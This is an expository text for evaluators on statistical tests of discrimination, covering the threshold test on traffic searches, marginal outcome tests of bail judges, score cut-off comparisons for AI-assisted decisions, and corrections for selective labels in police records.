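An evaluator has to run this calculation backwards, from the two rates to φ, λ and t. Two rates cannot settle three unknowns. The hypothetical red and blue drivers, whose search and success rates fit two opposite accounts of discrimination, show why. These are the beta distributions that Simoiu and colleagues used to construct the two cases:

| Case | Drivers | Average risk (φ) | λ | Threshold | Search rate | Success rate |
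|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 35% | 29.0 | 30% | 71% | 39% |
| 1 | Blue | 39% | 26.5 | 35% | 64% | 44% |
| 2 | Red | 35% | 30.6 | 30% | 71% | 39% |
| 2 | Blue | 34% | 6.2 | 25% | 64% | 44% |

The red drivers are nearly the same in both cases. Fewer blue drivers carry contraband in case 2, but their risks are more spread out, with a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points instead of 9. As a result, a lower threshold produces the same two rates.

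Searching every driver would reveal which case was true, because about 30% of the blue drivers whom officers don't search in case 1 are carrying contraband, compared with about 16% in case 2. But police records don't show whether those drivers were carrying contraband.

Simoiu and colleagues fill the gap with an assumption about how risk varies from place to place. Each racial group has its own level of φ and of λ, and each department shifts those levels by the same amount for every group:

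log-odds of φ for group r in department d = φ_r + φ_d

logarithm of λ for group r in department d = λ_r + λ_d

If the odds of carrying contraband are twice as high for stopped white drivers as for stopped Asian drivers in one department, they must be twice as high in every department. Each group in each department can still have its own threshold.

North Carolina's 100 departments and four racial groups make 400 combinations, with 1,200 unknowns and 800 observed rates. The assumption reduces the unknowns to 606, of which 400 are thresholds. In general, with D departments and R groups, the model has 2(D + R − 1) + DR unknowns and 2DR observed rates, so the rates outnumber the unknowns once there are at least three groups and five departments. With only two groups, there are two more unknowns than rates, however many departments there are.

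The assumption is about drivers whom police have already stopped, so it can fail because of how police choose whom to stop. Police in one town might stop Black drivers on slight pretexts while police in another stop everyone on the same grounds. The gap in risk between stopped Black and stopped white drivers would then differ between the two towns, and part of that difference could wrongly appear in the model's estimates as a difference in thresholds.

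The model also pools information between departments. It is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown, called a prior, and narrows that range using the data. The priors for individual departments centre on averages that the model estimates at the same time. If a department stopped only thirty Asian drivers, its estimated threshold for them will be close to the statewide average for Asian drivers, while a large department's estimate will depend mostly on its own records. The priors are wide. The prior for each group's φ, for example, runs from about 2% to 98%, and Simoiu and colleagues got the same main results with even wider priors.

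### Thresholds in North Carolina

Simoiu and colleagues fitted the model to the 4.5 million North Carolina stops. The thresholds below are averages over the 100 departments, weighted by each department's number of stops. Each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true average, provided the model is right.

| Driver's race | Search rate | Success rate | Estimated threshold | 95% interval |
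|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |

Black and Hispanic drivers faced a lower search threshold than white drivers in nearly every department. The success rate for Black drivers is only 3 percentage points below the rate for white drivers, but their estimated threshold is less than half the threshold for white drivers. The outcome test indicated discrimination against Asian drivers, but the threshold test does not. Under the model, their search and success rates are low because their risk is lower, and their threshold is almost the same as for white drivers.

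The two tests disagree even more on state patrol records from other parts of the country. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops across the United States* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017) reports that patrol officers found contraband in 28% of searches of white drivers, 28% of searches of Black drivers and 22% of searches of Hispanic drivers. An evaluator looking only at success rates would have concluded that officers held Black and white drivers to the same standard. The threshold test, which covered about 470,000 searches in nine states, gave thresholds of 20% for white drivers, 16% for Black drivers and 14% for Hispanic drivers, with intervals that do not overlap. Pierson and colleagues think that a small number of Black drivers who were very likely to be carrying contraband raised the group's success rate. The model inferred those drivers' risk from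 the counts, without a direct measurement.

### Why the tests disagree in Raleigh

In Raleigh, where searches of Black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers, the threshold test estimates a threshold of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. In the fitted risk distributions, Black drivers are four times as likely as white drivers to have a risk above 20%, which raises the success rate of searches of Black drivers. But officers also search Black drivers whose risk is between 6% and 9%, and would let white drivers with the same risk go.

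Simoiu and colleagues admit that it is hard to know which test is right about Raleigh, but they give three reasons for preferring their threshold test. First, Raleigh police searched 3% of Hispanic drivers and found contraband in 11% of those searches, so all the tests indicate discrimination against Hispanic drivers. This makes the outcome test's result for Black drivers look anomalous, but the evidence is weak because officers may treat Black and Hispanic drivers differently. Second, earlier research on traffic stops makes bias against white drivers unlikely, though it is not specific to Raleigh. Their third and best argument is that Black drivers had a higher rate of searches prompted by visible contraband, because the model did not use that information.

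The robust outcome test would be inconclusive in Raleigh, and the threshold test can give an answer there only because it assumes more about the risk distributions.

### Checks on the model

Simoiu and colleagues first checked whether the fitted model reproduces the data. Its search rates typically differed from the recorded ones by about 0.1 percentage points and its success rates by 2.9 points, with the smallest errors for the largest groups. A bad fit would have been a reason to reject the model, but passing this check doesn't show that the model is right, because both accounts of the red and blue drivers fit their search and success rates equally well.

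Thresholds differ between officers, and one officer's threshold may vary from day to day. To see how much this matters, Simoiu and colleagues simulated stops in which the threshold varied at random, with a standard deviation of up to 5 percentage points, and ran the threshold test on the simulated records. The estimates stayed fairly stable, and Black and Hispanic drivers still had clearly lower thresholds than white and Asian drivers. Five points is a lot of variation here, since lowering every department's threshold for Black drivers by that much would more than triple their search rate. But the simulation drew drivers' risks from the beta distributions the model had already fitted, so it could not test whether the beta shape was wrong.

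Variation in the search threshold is a bigger problem when it correlates with race than when it is random. If officers search more readily at night, and more of the drivers they stop at night are Black, the test will estimate a lower threshold for Black drivers even if officers ignore race. Simoiu and colleagues therefore ran the test separately by year, time of day, and the driver's age and gender. Thresholds varied between these subsets, but in each they were lower for Black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers.

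Some searches also have a lower legal standard. Officers need only reasonable suspicion to frisk for weapons or to search someone on probation, and they often search people routinely after an arrest. When the analysis includes only searches based on probable cause and leaves out those probably triggered by a driver's probation, the thresholds are 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers. Black and Hispanic drivers still face the lowest thresholds, but the white threshold rises by 25 points and the Black threshold by only one, and Hispanic drivers no longer have the lowest. An evaluator could reasonably report that officers searched Black drivers on weaker evidence than white drivers, but should be wary of quoting 7% as the standard they applied.

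Simoiu and colleagues also ran placebo tests, replacing race with the day of the week and then with the season. Officers have little reason to search on much weaker evidence on some days or in some seasons, and the estimated thresholds differed only slightly across them.

These checks do not rule out two innocent explanations. Officers may accept weaker evidence when they suspect cocaine than when they suspect marijuana, and may suspect cocaine more often when the driver is Black or Hispanic. The North Carolina records do not include the suspected offence. Departments may search more readily in heavily policed neighbourhoods, where a search takes less effort to arrange. If more Black drivers pass through those neighbourhoods, the department's average threshold for them will be lower even if every officer treats drivers within each neighbourhood alike.

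### A faster version of the test

Fitting the model can take hours because beta distributions are slow to compute with. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) replaces them with discriminant distributions. In this version, every person gives off a signal of suspicion. The signals of people carrying nothing follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of carriers follow a bell curve of the same width centred on a higher value, δ. The officer converts the signal into the probability that the person is a carrier, taking into account how common carriers are. The larger δ is, the more easily officers can tell carriers from everyone else.

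Let x be the signal at which the probability reaches the threshold t, and let N(x) be the share of a standard bell curve above x. Then

search rate = (1 − φ) × N(x) + φ × N(x − δ)

success rate = φ × N(x − δ) ÷ search rate

The first term of the search rate covers people carrying nothing, and the second covers carriers. Computers can evaluate bell curves very quickly. The new version took 42 seconds to estimate frisking thresholds from 2.7 million pedestrian stops in New York City between 2008 and 2012, while the old one took nearly two hours. The speed matters because evaluators have to run the test many times to check it. Pierson and colleagues ran it nearly 100 times for their paper. They estimate that those runs would have taken about two months with beta distributions.

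Pierson and colleagues also extended the test to the decision to stop someone. Police keep no record of the people they let pass, so the extension uses census figures for the population and assumes that officers are equally likely to encounter anyone who lives in a precinct. This is doubtful in New York because of commuters and tourists, so the researchers varied the white share of the people officers encounter from half the census figure to double it. The stop threshold stayed between 5.7% and 6.1% for white pedestrians, 1.8% and 2.1% for Hispanic pedestrians, and 0.8% and 1.2% for Black pedestrians.

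### How much depends on the assumed shape

The fast version also served as a check on the old one, because it assumes a different shape for the risk distributions. On the New York frisks, the two sets of thresholds had a correlation of 0.95, and both versions indicated discrimination against Black and Hispanic pedestrians. This is good evidence that the direction of the New York result does not depend on which of these two families is used. It is weaker evidence about the size of the thresholds, since two sets of numbers can be highly correlated even if one is consistently lower. Discriminant distributions can also approximate many beta distributions fairly closely, so the agreement is little evidence that the result would hold for shapes that neither family can approximate, such as a group in which every driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband.

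The invented department has a search rate of 13.4% and a success rate of 28%. If 10% of drivers are carriers, the threshold is 20% with the beta distribution and only slightly lower, 18.6%, with a discriminant distribution. But the same two rates also fit a discriminant distribution in which only 6% of drivers are carriers, and the threshold is then 12%. The estimate depends heavily on how much contraband is in the cars that officers never searched. In North Carolina, officers left 96% of cars unsearched, and the model estimates how much contraband was in them from the assumed shape of the distribution and the comparisons between departments.

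Goel, who helped create the threshold test, later wrote with Gaebler that the test is sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not determine its estimates. Their robust outcome test does not require the analyst to choose a family of curves.

Shea (2023), in *Testing for Racial Bias in Police Traffic Searches*, also avoids choosing a family. He looks for every pattern of search preferences that could have produced an officer's records, and calls the officer biased only if none of them treats white and minority drivers alike. He also lets the threshold vary at random, so an officer might search 20% of white drivers with a 10% risk and 40% of equally risky minority drivers. To narrow the possibilities, Shea uses variables, such as the hour and day of the stop, that he assumes affect which drivers an officer stops but not the officer's preferences. An officer who becomes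 more willing to search late at night would violate this assumption.

Of the 50 Nashville officers who searched the most drivers, six failed Shea's test at the 5% significance level. Two or three might have failed by chance even if none were biased. The other 44 may still have been biased, because several patterns of preferences can fit an officer's records, and the officer passes if any of them is unbiased. The method also needs far more data on each officer than most agencies could supply. These 50 averaged more than 2,100 stops and 250 searches of each group.

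The estimates can also become unstable when an evaluator splits the data. In *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, Yuan and Ye (2026) applied the fast version to New York stops made around twilight, fitting the daylight and dark stops separately. The estimated risk distributions for the same racial group differed sharply between daylight and darkness. Yuan and Ye consider this a fault, because people are unlikely to change what they carry at sunset. Another possible explanation is that officers judge people differently when they can see less, since the risk distribution describes officers' estimates.

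Yuan and Ye require the risk distribution to be the same in daylight and darkness, and the threshold in darkness to be no higher than the one in daylight. They argue that this also makes the thresholds of different groups more alike after dark, but that doesn't follow. Daylight thresholds of 50% and 40% could fall to 45% and 20% in darkness, which would more than double the gap. In simulations of 50 precincts, the new version detected more of the biased precincts than the standard test did, but it estimated the thresholds less accurately. Yuan and Ye attribute the standard test's better accuracy to overfitting. An evaluator who needs to know the size of a threshold should still be cautious about the new version, especially because the simulated data met its assumptions.

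### Using the test on AI-assisted decisions

Most of these studies concern officers working without AI, but the model would also apply to officers who see a risk score before deciding whether to search. An evaluator needs records from many sites. Five sites and three groups are the bare minimum given the number of unknowns, and estimates will be more dependable with dozens of sites. A benefits agency that handles every claim in one office has no other sites for comparison, although regional teams might serve as sites if they set their own standards. The sites should also use the system in similar ways. If only some sites have a risk score that makes one group easier to judge, the assumption that groups differ in the same way at every site is likely to fail.

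Each site must record, for every group, how many people officials considered, how many they acted on and how each of those decisions turned out. For an arrest after a face match, the outcome might be whether police had the right person. Police may not learn this for months, and a conviction that rests on the same match cannot confirm that the match was correct.

Finally, the decision has to resemble a threshold rule, with officials acting only on people above some level of risk. Random checks do not follow such a rule, so the evaluator should remove them before running the test. Caseworkers who review the 50 highest-scoring claims each week come closer, though their threshold moves with the number and quality of the claims. The model fits badly if officers search everyone the software flags and also anyone they find suspicious themselves, because the estimated threshold will mix two standards.

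As with the robust outcome test, a lower threshold for one group may come from a score that exaggerates the group's risk rather than from the officials. The evaluator needs the scores as well as the counts to find out which.

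## Comparing borderline cases when judges are assigned by chance

The threshold test depends on an assumed shape for the risk distribution. In some courts, a rota assigns cases to judges, so an evaluator doesn't need that assumption. Strict and lenient judges then receive similar defendants, and those whom only the lenient judge would release are close to the threshold. Becker's argument about discrimination concerns such borderline cases. A marginal outcome test compares their outcomes between groups.

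In 1932, criminologists in New Jersey reported that the strictest judge in their study imprisoned 57.7% of convicted defendants and the most lenient only 33.6%, although the court assigned cases at random. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) recounts this study and lists at least 136 others that use differences between officials to estimate the effects of their decisions, on subjects such as foster care, patents and disability benefits.

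### A strict judge and a lenient judge

In a hypothetical court, a rota assigns 100 white and 100 Black defendants to each of two judges. The strict judge releases 70% of each group before trial, and the lenient judge releases 80%. Some released defendants then commit misconduct, meaning they miss a court date or commit a new crime before their case ends.

| Per 100 defendants assigned | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Difference |
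|---|---|---|---|
| Released, in each group | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| Misconduct, white defendants | 14 | 17 | 3 |
| Misconduct, Black defendants | 14 | 16 | 2 |

The misconduct figures cover all 100 defendants, including those in jail, who cannot commit pretrial misconduct and so count as zero. Because the rota makes the two judges' defendants alike, the three extra cases of misconduct among white defendants come from the ten extra releases. Let R be a judge's release rate and M the share of all assigned defendants who commit misconduct. Then

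marginal misconduct rate = (M for the lenient judge − M for the strict judge) ÷ (R for the lenient judge − R for the strict judge)

The rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%, for white defendants and 2 ÷ 10, or 20%, for Black defendants. Near the threshold, these judges accept more risk from white defendants than from Black defendants. The decision-rate test would miss this because the release rates are equal. The outcome test would nearly miss it too, because the misconduct rate among the strict judge's released defendants is 20% in both groups, and among the lenient judge's it is 21% for white defendants and 20% for Black defendants.

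The ten extra defendants' risks lie anywhere between the strict judge's threshold and the lenient judge's, so a little inframarginality remains. It shrinks when a court has many judges with closely spaced release rates, but close spacing also makes the estimate less precise. With a difference of ten releases, one more case of misconduct among the lenient judge's white defendants would raise the marginal rate from 30% to 40%, so studies of this kind need tens of thousands of cases.

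### What the comparison assumes

The judge must affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining the defendant. Chyn and colleagues give the example of a judge who also decides about court-appointed lawyers. If having a lawyer changes what happens to defendants, a comparison of judges would mix the effect of the lawyer with the effect of release.

The comparison also assumes monotonicity, meaning that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would release. Suppose instead that, out of 100 defendants, the lenient judge would release 15 whom the strict judge would detain, and detain 5 whom the strict judge would release. The release rates still differ by ten points. If 20% of the 15 and 60% of the 5 would commit misconduct if released, each group adds three cases, so both judges have the same number of misconduct cases. The formula then gives a marginal misconduct rate of 0%,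 although six of these 20 defendants would commit misconduct if released.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) explain in *Leniency Designs* that monotonicity means all judges rank defendants in the same order and differ only in where they draw the line. They doubt that this holds exactly in most settings, because officials weigh several criteria and some are more skilled than others. Differences in skill, for example, account for about 40% of the variation in how readily radiologists make a diagnosis. They also cite Sigstad, who studied panels on which several judges decide the same case. Panel judges often broke the assumption, but their disagreements were too mild to distort estimates much. Bail judges, who may see a defendant by video for a few minutes, could disagree more.

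Researchers can check the assumption indirectly. If judges rank defendants alike, two judges with the same release rate release the same kinds of people, and the same share of their defendants should commit misconduct. Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie (2019) built a formal test on this idea in *Judging Judge Fixed Effects*. They also showed that a weaker condition, in which judges agree on average, is enough to estimate the average effect of release on defendants whose release depends on the judge. Chyn and colleagues note that estimating effects for each judge's borderline defendants still requires the strict assumption.

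### Bail hearings in Miami and Philadelphia

*Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) used this method to test bail judges for racial bias. The study covered 162,836 cases in Philadelphia from 2010 to 2014 and 93,417 in Miami-Dade from 2006 to 2014. Philadelphia's bail judges work full time in rotating eight-hour shifts. Miami's are trial judges who cover weekend bail hearings once or twice a year. The study dropped Miami's weekday hearings because the court did not assign those by chance.

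For each defendant, the study measured the judge's leniency by the share of other defendants the judge released that year, compared with other judges at the same court and time. It left out the defendant's own case because including it would make the measure partly reflect the defendant's own risk, which the method is meant to exclude. The study measured leniency separately for white and Black defendants because about 18% of judges, who heard 8% of the cases, ranked differently in leniency towards the two groups.

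Judges with different levels of leniency had very similar defendants, as expected under chance assignment. A judge who had released 10 percentage points more of the other defendants was only 3.9 points more likely to release the next one, probably because the measure of leniency is noisy, as a typical Miami judge heard only 179 cases a year. The noise does not bias the marginal rate, because it shrinks the differences in release and in misconduct by the same proportion.

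Misconduct in the main analysis means a new arrest before the case ended. The averages in the table come from the study's *Online Appendix* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2020) and adjust for recorded differences between defendants.

| Rearrest rate | White defendants | Black defendants | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 18.1% | 18.8% | −0.7 |
| Marginal, main estimate | 23.6% | 1.4% | 22.2 |
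| Marginal, every judge weighted equally | 24.9% | 1.7% | 23.1 |

The average rates suggest, if anything, that judges were harder on white defendants. The marginal rates strongly suggest the opposite, and Arnold and colleagues concluded that judges were biased against Black defendants. They also ran Anwar and Fang's test, which depends on the official's race, and it indicated no bias. That test fails when Black and white judges have similar gaps, as they did here.

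The size of the gap is very uncertain, with a standard error of 10.1 points and a 95% interval from about 2 to 42 points. The evidence also comes mostly from Miami, where the gap was about 25 points. In Philadelphia, which supplied nearly two-thirds of the cases, the gap was 4.5 points, with an interval from about −31 to 40, so the data there are compatible with no bias and with more bias than in Miami. Philadelphia had only seven bail judges, compared with 170 in Miami. With so few judges, the remaining inframarginality alone could shift the main estimate there by as much as 16 points, compared with at most 1.1 points for both cities together.

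Arnold and colleagues think the most likely cause is a stereotype that exaggerates the danger of releasing Black defendants. In Miami, the gap was 49 points among less experienced judges and not statistically significant among experienced ones. Practice might reduce prediction errors, but it would not obviously reduce racial hostility. The difference between the two groups of judges could still be due to chance, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

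Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of crime. If police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people who have committed a new offence, the true marginal rate for Black defendants is even lower relative to the white rate, and the study understates the gap.

### The dispute over what the gap means

In 2020, the economists Ivan Canay, Magne Mogstad and Jack Mountjoy argued that a gap in misconduct rates between marginal white and Black defendants need not mean the judge is biased, because the judge's standard may also depend on characteristics other than race. Suppose a judge wants to protect people's jobs, and releases employed defendants whose risk of misconduct is up to 30% but unemployed ones only up to 10%, whatever their race. If 80% of marginal white defendants and 30% of marginal Black defendants have jobs, their misconduct rates are 26% and 16% respectively. The outcome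 test would show a gap of 10 points, although the judge would treat a white and a Black defendant with the same risk and employment status identically.

The test can also miss bias. Another judge might use thresholds of 30% for white defendants with jobs and 10% for those without, but 25% and 5% for Black defendants. If half of the marginal white defendants and three-quarters of the marginal Black defendants have jobs, both groups have a marginal misconduct rate of 20%. This judge passes the test despite holding every Black defendant to a stricter standard than a white defendant with the same employment status. Canay and his co-authors concluded that the test is valid only if the judge's standard depends on race and nothing else, a condition they considered very restrictive.

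Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2020), in *Comment on Canay, Mogstad, and Mountjoy (2020)*, replied that their critics used a different definition of bias, under which a judge is biased against Black defendants only if the standard is stricter for them at every combination of other characteristics. A judge who was harsher on poor Black defendants but not on rich ones would not count as biased, even if 99% of defendants were poor. They also described a judge who is stricter with everyone from a mostly Black neighbourhood out of hostility to its residents, although living there does not predict risk. That judge would count as unbiased for treating white and Black residents alike, yet American law can treat such conduct as discrimination.

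Arnold, Dobbie and Yang did, however, amend their own article. The published definition of bias compared a judge's standards for white and Black defendants with the same characteristics. The *Correction Appendix* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2020) replaces it with a comparison "at the margin", where the white and Black defendants may differ in other ways. Under the new definition, a gap in marginal misconduct almost automatically implies bias, because bias now means little more than a gap in thresholds at the margin. The change repairs the article's logic but drops the claim that the judges preferred white defendants to Black defendants who were otherwise the same.

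When Arnold and colleagues reweighted the cases so that Black and white defendants had the same recorded characteristics, such as age, charges and previous offences, the gap was 23.8 points, so differences in these characteristics do not seem to explain it. The court records leave out some things a judge might consider, such as employment. Related research found that marginal white defendants were no more likely than marginal Black defendants to have a formal job up to four years after the hearing. This is evidence against employment as the explanation, but other unrecorded characteristics could still explain the gap.

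*What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* (Hull, 2021) offers a more useful way to read the result. If a judge used race and any other information to predict misconduct accurately, and applied the same 20% threshold to everyone, the marginal misconduct rate would be 20% in both groups. A gap therefore shows that the judge did something else, such as applying different thresholds to different races, predicting badly, or pursuing an aim other than preventing misconduct.

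On this reading, the judge who protects jobs also departs from accurate prediction. Whether that is wrong depends on the judge's legal duties, which are narrow for bail judges. If an agency lets its staff weigh hardship as well as risk, the outcome measured in the test would need to include hardship, or the test would count a permitted aim as bias.

Unlike the critics' definition, Hull's interpretation does not require a list of everything the judge noticed. It cannot show what the judge intended, and a judge with mistaken beliefs can pass the test by luck. It also leaves out accurate statistical discrimination, in which officials treat race as a genuine predictor of risk. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* makes the same point about marginal outcome tests in general. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses a broader measure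 that includes accurate statistical discrimination.

The Miami and Philadelphia estimates also suggest that judges predicted risk inaccurately. A judge who ranked defendants correctly by risk would release the safest first, so marginal defendants would be riskier than the average released defendant. White defendants fit this pattern, but marginal Black defendants had a rearrest rate of 1.4%, far below the average of 18.8%. Arnold and colleagues infer that all the judges released some risky Black defendants but disagreed about safer ones.

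A rate so close to zero could instead mean that judges ranked Black defendants in different orders, as in the invented example where the formula gives 0%. Arnold and colleagues checked whether lenient and strict judges differed in how well they judged risk, and found no sign that they did. Their check relies on risk predicted from court records, so it could miss disagreements about a defendant's manner or circumstances.

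The critics are right that the study cannot show a preference for white defendants over otherwise identical Black ones. There is better evidence that judges in Miami did not simply predict rearrest accurately and apply one threshold, though it depends on the judges ranking defendants in roughly the same order. If the estimates are right, releasing 100 more marginal Black defendants and 100 fewer marginal white ones would have led to about 22 fewer rearrests with the same number of people in jail, whatever the judges' motives were.

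### Marginal cases at a score cut-off

When an AI system gives each person a score, an evaluator can identify marginal cases without randomly assigned judges. Suppose a benefits agency automatically investigates every claim that scores 70 or more. The marginal claims are those that score exactly 70, which the evaluator can find in the agency's files. If investigators find fraud in 30% of one group's claims at that score and 20% of another's, the system is triggering investigations of the second group at a lower risk of fraud.

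Hull shows that when decisions depend only on the score, a marginal outcome test is the same as checking calibration at the cut-off, meaning whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. Obermeyer and colleagues ran this kind of check by comparing the health of Black and white patients with equal scores. The check describes the standard the system applies and does not measure the effect of deploying it.

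More often the score produces a recommendation and an official decides. Take an invented tool that scores defendants from 0 to 100 and recommends release for anyone below 40. Defendants who score 39 and 40 have almost the same risk, but the judge sees a recommendation to release only the one who scored 39. Suppose judges release 74% of defendants just below the cut-off and 62% of those just above it. If nothing else changes at 40, the recommendation causes the 12-percentage-point difference. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. The economist Alex Albright has also used a cut-off to study judges in Kentucky.

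The same comparison can provide a marginal outcome, the misconduct rate of defendants released because of the recommendation. If 15 of every 100 defendants just below the cut-off commit misconduct and 12 of every 100 just above it do, this rate is the 3 extra cases of misconduct divided by the 12 extra releases, or 25%. These defendants are marginal both because their score is near 40 and because the recommendation is enough to change the judge's mind. An evaluator could calculate the rate separately for white and Black defendants. A higher rate for white defendants might mean that the score understates their risk, or that judges override the tool differently for the two groups, so the evaluator would also have to check calibration at the same score.

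The 12-point difference is the effect of crossing the cut-off, not of having the system. Judges see a score and a recommendation on both sides of the cut-off, but would see neither without the system. Because the defendants are nearly identical, judges without the system would release about the same share on each side, but we cannot tell from this comparison what that share would be.

| Release rate without the tool | Effect of the tool just below 40 | Effect of the tool just above 40 |
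|---|---|---|
| 62% | +12 points | 0 |
| 68% | +6 points | −6 points |
| 74% | 0 | −12 points |
| 80% | −6 points | −18 points |

Every row has the same 12-point jump at the cut-off. In the first row the tool only increases releases, in the third it only increases detentions, and in the last it increases detentions on both sides of the cut-off. The jump can also be zero when the deployment effect is large. If judges ignored the recommendation but became more cautious whenever they saw any score, release rates could fall by the same amount at 39 and 40. The comparison covers only people near the cut-off, so it does not show how the tool affects someone who scores 10 or 90.

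Officials can bias the comparison if they know where the cut-off is. If it is 40, someone who wants a defendant released might record an answer differently to bring a score of 41 down to 39, and the people just above and just below the cut-off would then no longer be alike. An unusually large number of scores just below 40 would suggest that this is happening. The comparison is also weaker when a tool has only six possible scores, because people one score apart may differ considerably in risk. In face matching, the evaluator would need a record of the faces that scored just too low to appear on the operator's list, and police may not keep one.

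### Where the method cannot be used

Gaebler and Goel point out that comparing officials requires near-random assignment and records of which official made each decision. Many agencies lack one or both. Chyn and colleagues warn that assignment is not random when some judges specialise in certain cases or work at particular times. Comparing judges within the same shift or specialism can solve this, but only if several of them share the work. A fraud team that sends its hardest cases to its most experienced investigator cannot use the method for those cases.

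Adopting an AI system can weaken the method. If judges begin to follow the same recommendations, their release rates will move closer together. In the invented court, the gap between the judges might shrink from 10 points to 2. One extra case of misconduct per 100 defendants would then change the marginal rate by 50 points instead of 10.

When a single automated system makes every decision, researchers can't compare it with a stricter or more lenient decision-maker. Cases near the cut-off are still marginal, but outcomes may be missing on one side of it. The benefits agency learns whether a claim that scored 70 was fraudulent, but usually not whether one that scored 69 was.

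The agency could run an experiment to create its own comparison. Hull describes an ideal test in which a decision-maker acts more or less readily for a random set of people. For an automated system, this could mean using a cut-off score of 65 to select claims for investigation in a randomly chosen set, and 70 in the rest. The extra investigations would show how much fraud there is in each group among claims scoring 65 to 69. Both sets of claims would still go through the system, so the experiment would compare two of its settings but would not show what caseworkers would have done without it.

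## Correcting for cases whose outcomes are never seen

Most records an evaluator uses have gaps, as the benefits agency's do for claims below its cut-off. The problem of selective labels arises when records contain outcomes only for people who received a certain decision. For example, court records show misconduct only among the defendants judges release. Police stop records omit everyone officers saw but did not stop. An AI system can also alter the records by changing whom officials stop, investigate or arrest.

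### Outcomes that only one decision reveals

In a hypothetical court, a judge sees 100 white and 100 Black defendants. In each group, 30 would commit misconduct if released. The judge detains 30 people from each group but is better at identifying risky defendants who are white than those who are Black.

| Per 100 defendants | White | Black | Does the court find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, commit misconduct | 10 | 20 | yes |
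| Released, comply | 60 | 50 | yes |
| Detained, would have committed misconduct | 20 | 10 | no |
| Detained, would have complied | 10 | 20 | no |

Among released defendants, 14% of white defendants and 29% of Black defendants commit misconduct, so an outcome test would suggest that the judge is more lenient towards Black defendants. But the judge jailed 20 Black defendants who would have complied, and only 10 white defendants who would have. This can't be seen in the court's records, which would be the same if 25 of the 30 detained Black defendants would have committed misconduct instead of 10.

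Doctors have long known this problem as verification bias. A study of diagnostic accuracy can mislead if it includes only patients who had the definitive test for the disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines the problem in software that predicts acute heart disease from electrocardiograms. Lenders have the same problem because they see repayment only for the applicants they approve. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair a lending algorithm would be for all applicants.

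### Records that begin with a stop

Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 minority drivers behave identically on the road. Police stop 100 of the white drivers for clear offences. They stop 100 minority drivers for the same offences and another 100 on slight pretexts. Officers search a tenth of the stopped drivers in each group and find contraband in 3 of 10 searches of white drivers and 6 of 20 searches of minority drivers. In the stop records, both groups have a search rate of 10% and a success rate of 30%. Neither the decision-rate test nor the outcome test detects a disparity, although minority drivers were searched twice as often.

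Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argue that biased stops also distort comparisons among the people police did stop. They distinguish encounters in which officers would stop a person of any race, for example during a violent crime, from those in which officers would stop the person only if they belonged to a minority, perhaps for what New York police called "furtive movements". Recorded stops of minority civilians include both kinds, while recorded stops of white civilians are all or nearly all of the first kind.

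The mixture can make police look biased against white people when they are actually biased against minorities. In a hypothetical city, officers observe 1,000 white and 1,000 minority civilians who behave alike. In each group, 50 are involved in serious crimes and 100 make furtive movements. Officers stop everyone involved in serious crimes, but stop only minority civilians for furtive movements.

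| | White | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for serious crimes | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, officers use force | 10 | 15 |
| Stops for furtive movements | 0 | 100 |
| Of these, officers use force | 0 | 5 |
| Share of all stops with force | 20% | 13% |

In this example, officers used force on 20 minority civilians but would have used it on only 10 if they had treated them like white civilians. A researcher with only the stop records would see less force per stop against minorities than against white civilians. Comparing only stops for serious crimes would help here. Knox and colleagues argue that real records do not show which minority civilians an officer would have ignored if they had been white, and that controlling for the recorded details often can't solve this problem.

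Knox and colleagues applied a correction to New York City's stop records. An analysis that assumes unbiased stops suggests that police handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic civilians because of racial bias between 2003 and 2013. With the correction, the estimate is about 56,000, and the estimated share of uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians that were discriminatory rises from 10% to 39%.

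These corrected figures depend on the share of minority stops that were discriminatory. The records do not contain this share, so Knox and colleagues took it from earlier research. A later *Corrigendum* by Knox, Lowe and Mummolo concerns the value they used for it in some estimates, so the exact numbers need care. The method also assumes that officers never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a minority civilian pass, and that stops made only because of race are no more likely to lead to force than other stops. Both assumptions seem reasonable on average, but the first would fail if officers stop white people in mostly Black neighbourhoods on suspicion of buying drugs. Results were similar after Knox and colleagues dropped all stops for suspected drug deals.

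Estimating the effect of race across all encounters, including those that never led to a stop, requires knowing how many white and minority civilians the police observed in comparable circumstances. The police do not record this, and census figures are a poor substitute.

### When a researcher can start from the record

Knox and colleagues suggested that their criticism applies to many other studies of discrimination. In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020), Gaebler, Cai and colleagues reply that whether it does depends on whose decision the researcher is studying and when that person learned the subject's race.

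Their main example is a prosecutor who reads a police report and decides whether to charge the person arrested. The arrest may have been discriminatory, but it happened before the prosecutor saw the file. One can therefore imagine an experiment in which someone changes the stated race in the file after the arrest and leaves everything else alone. The difference in charging rates would measure the prosecutor's discrimination among people who had been arrested:

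second-stage effect = average, over arrested people, of (charged if the file says Black − charged if the file says white)

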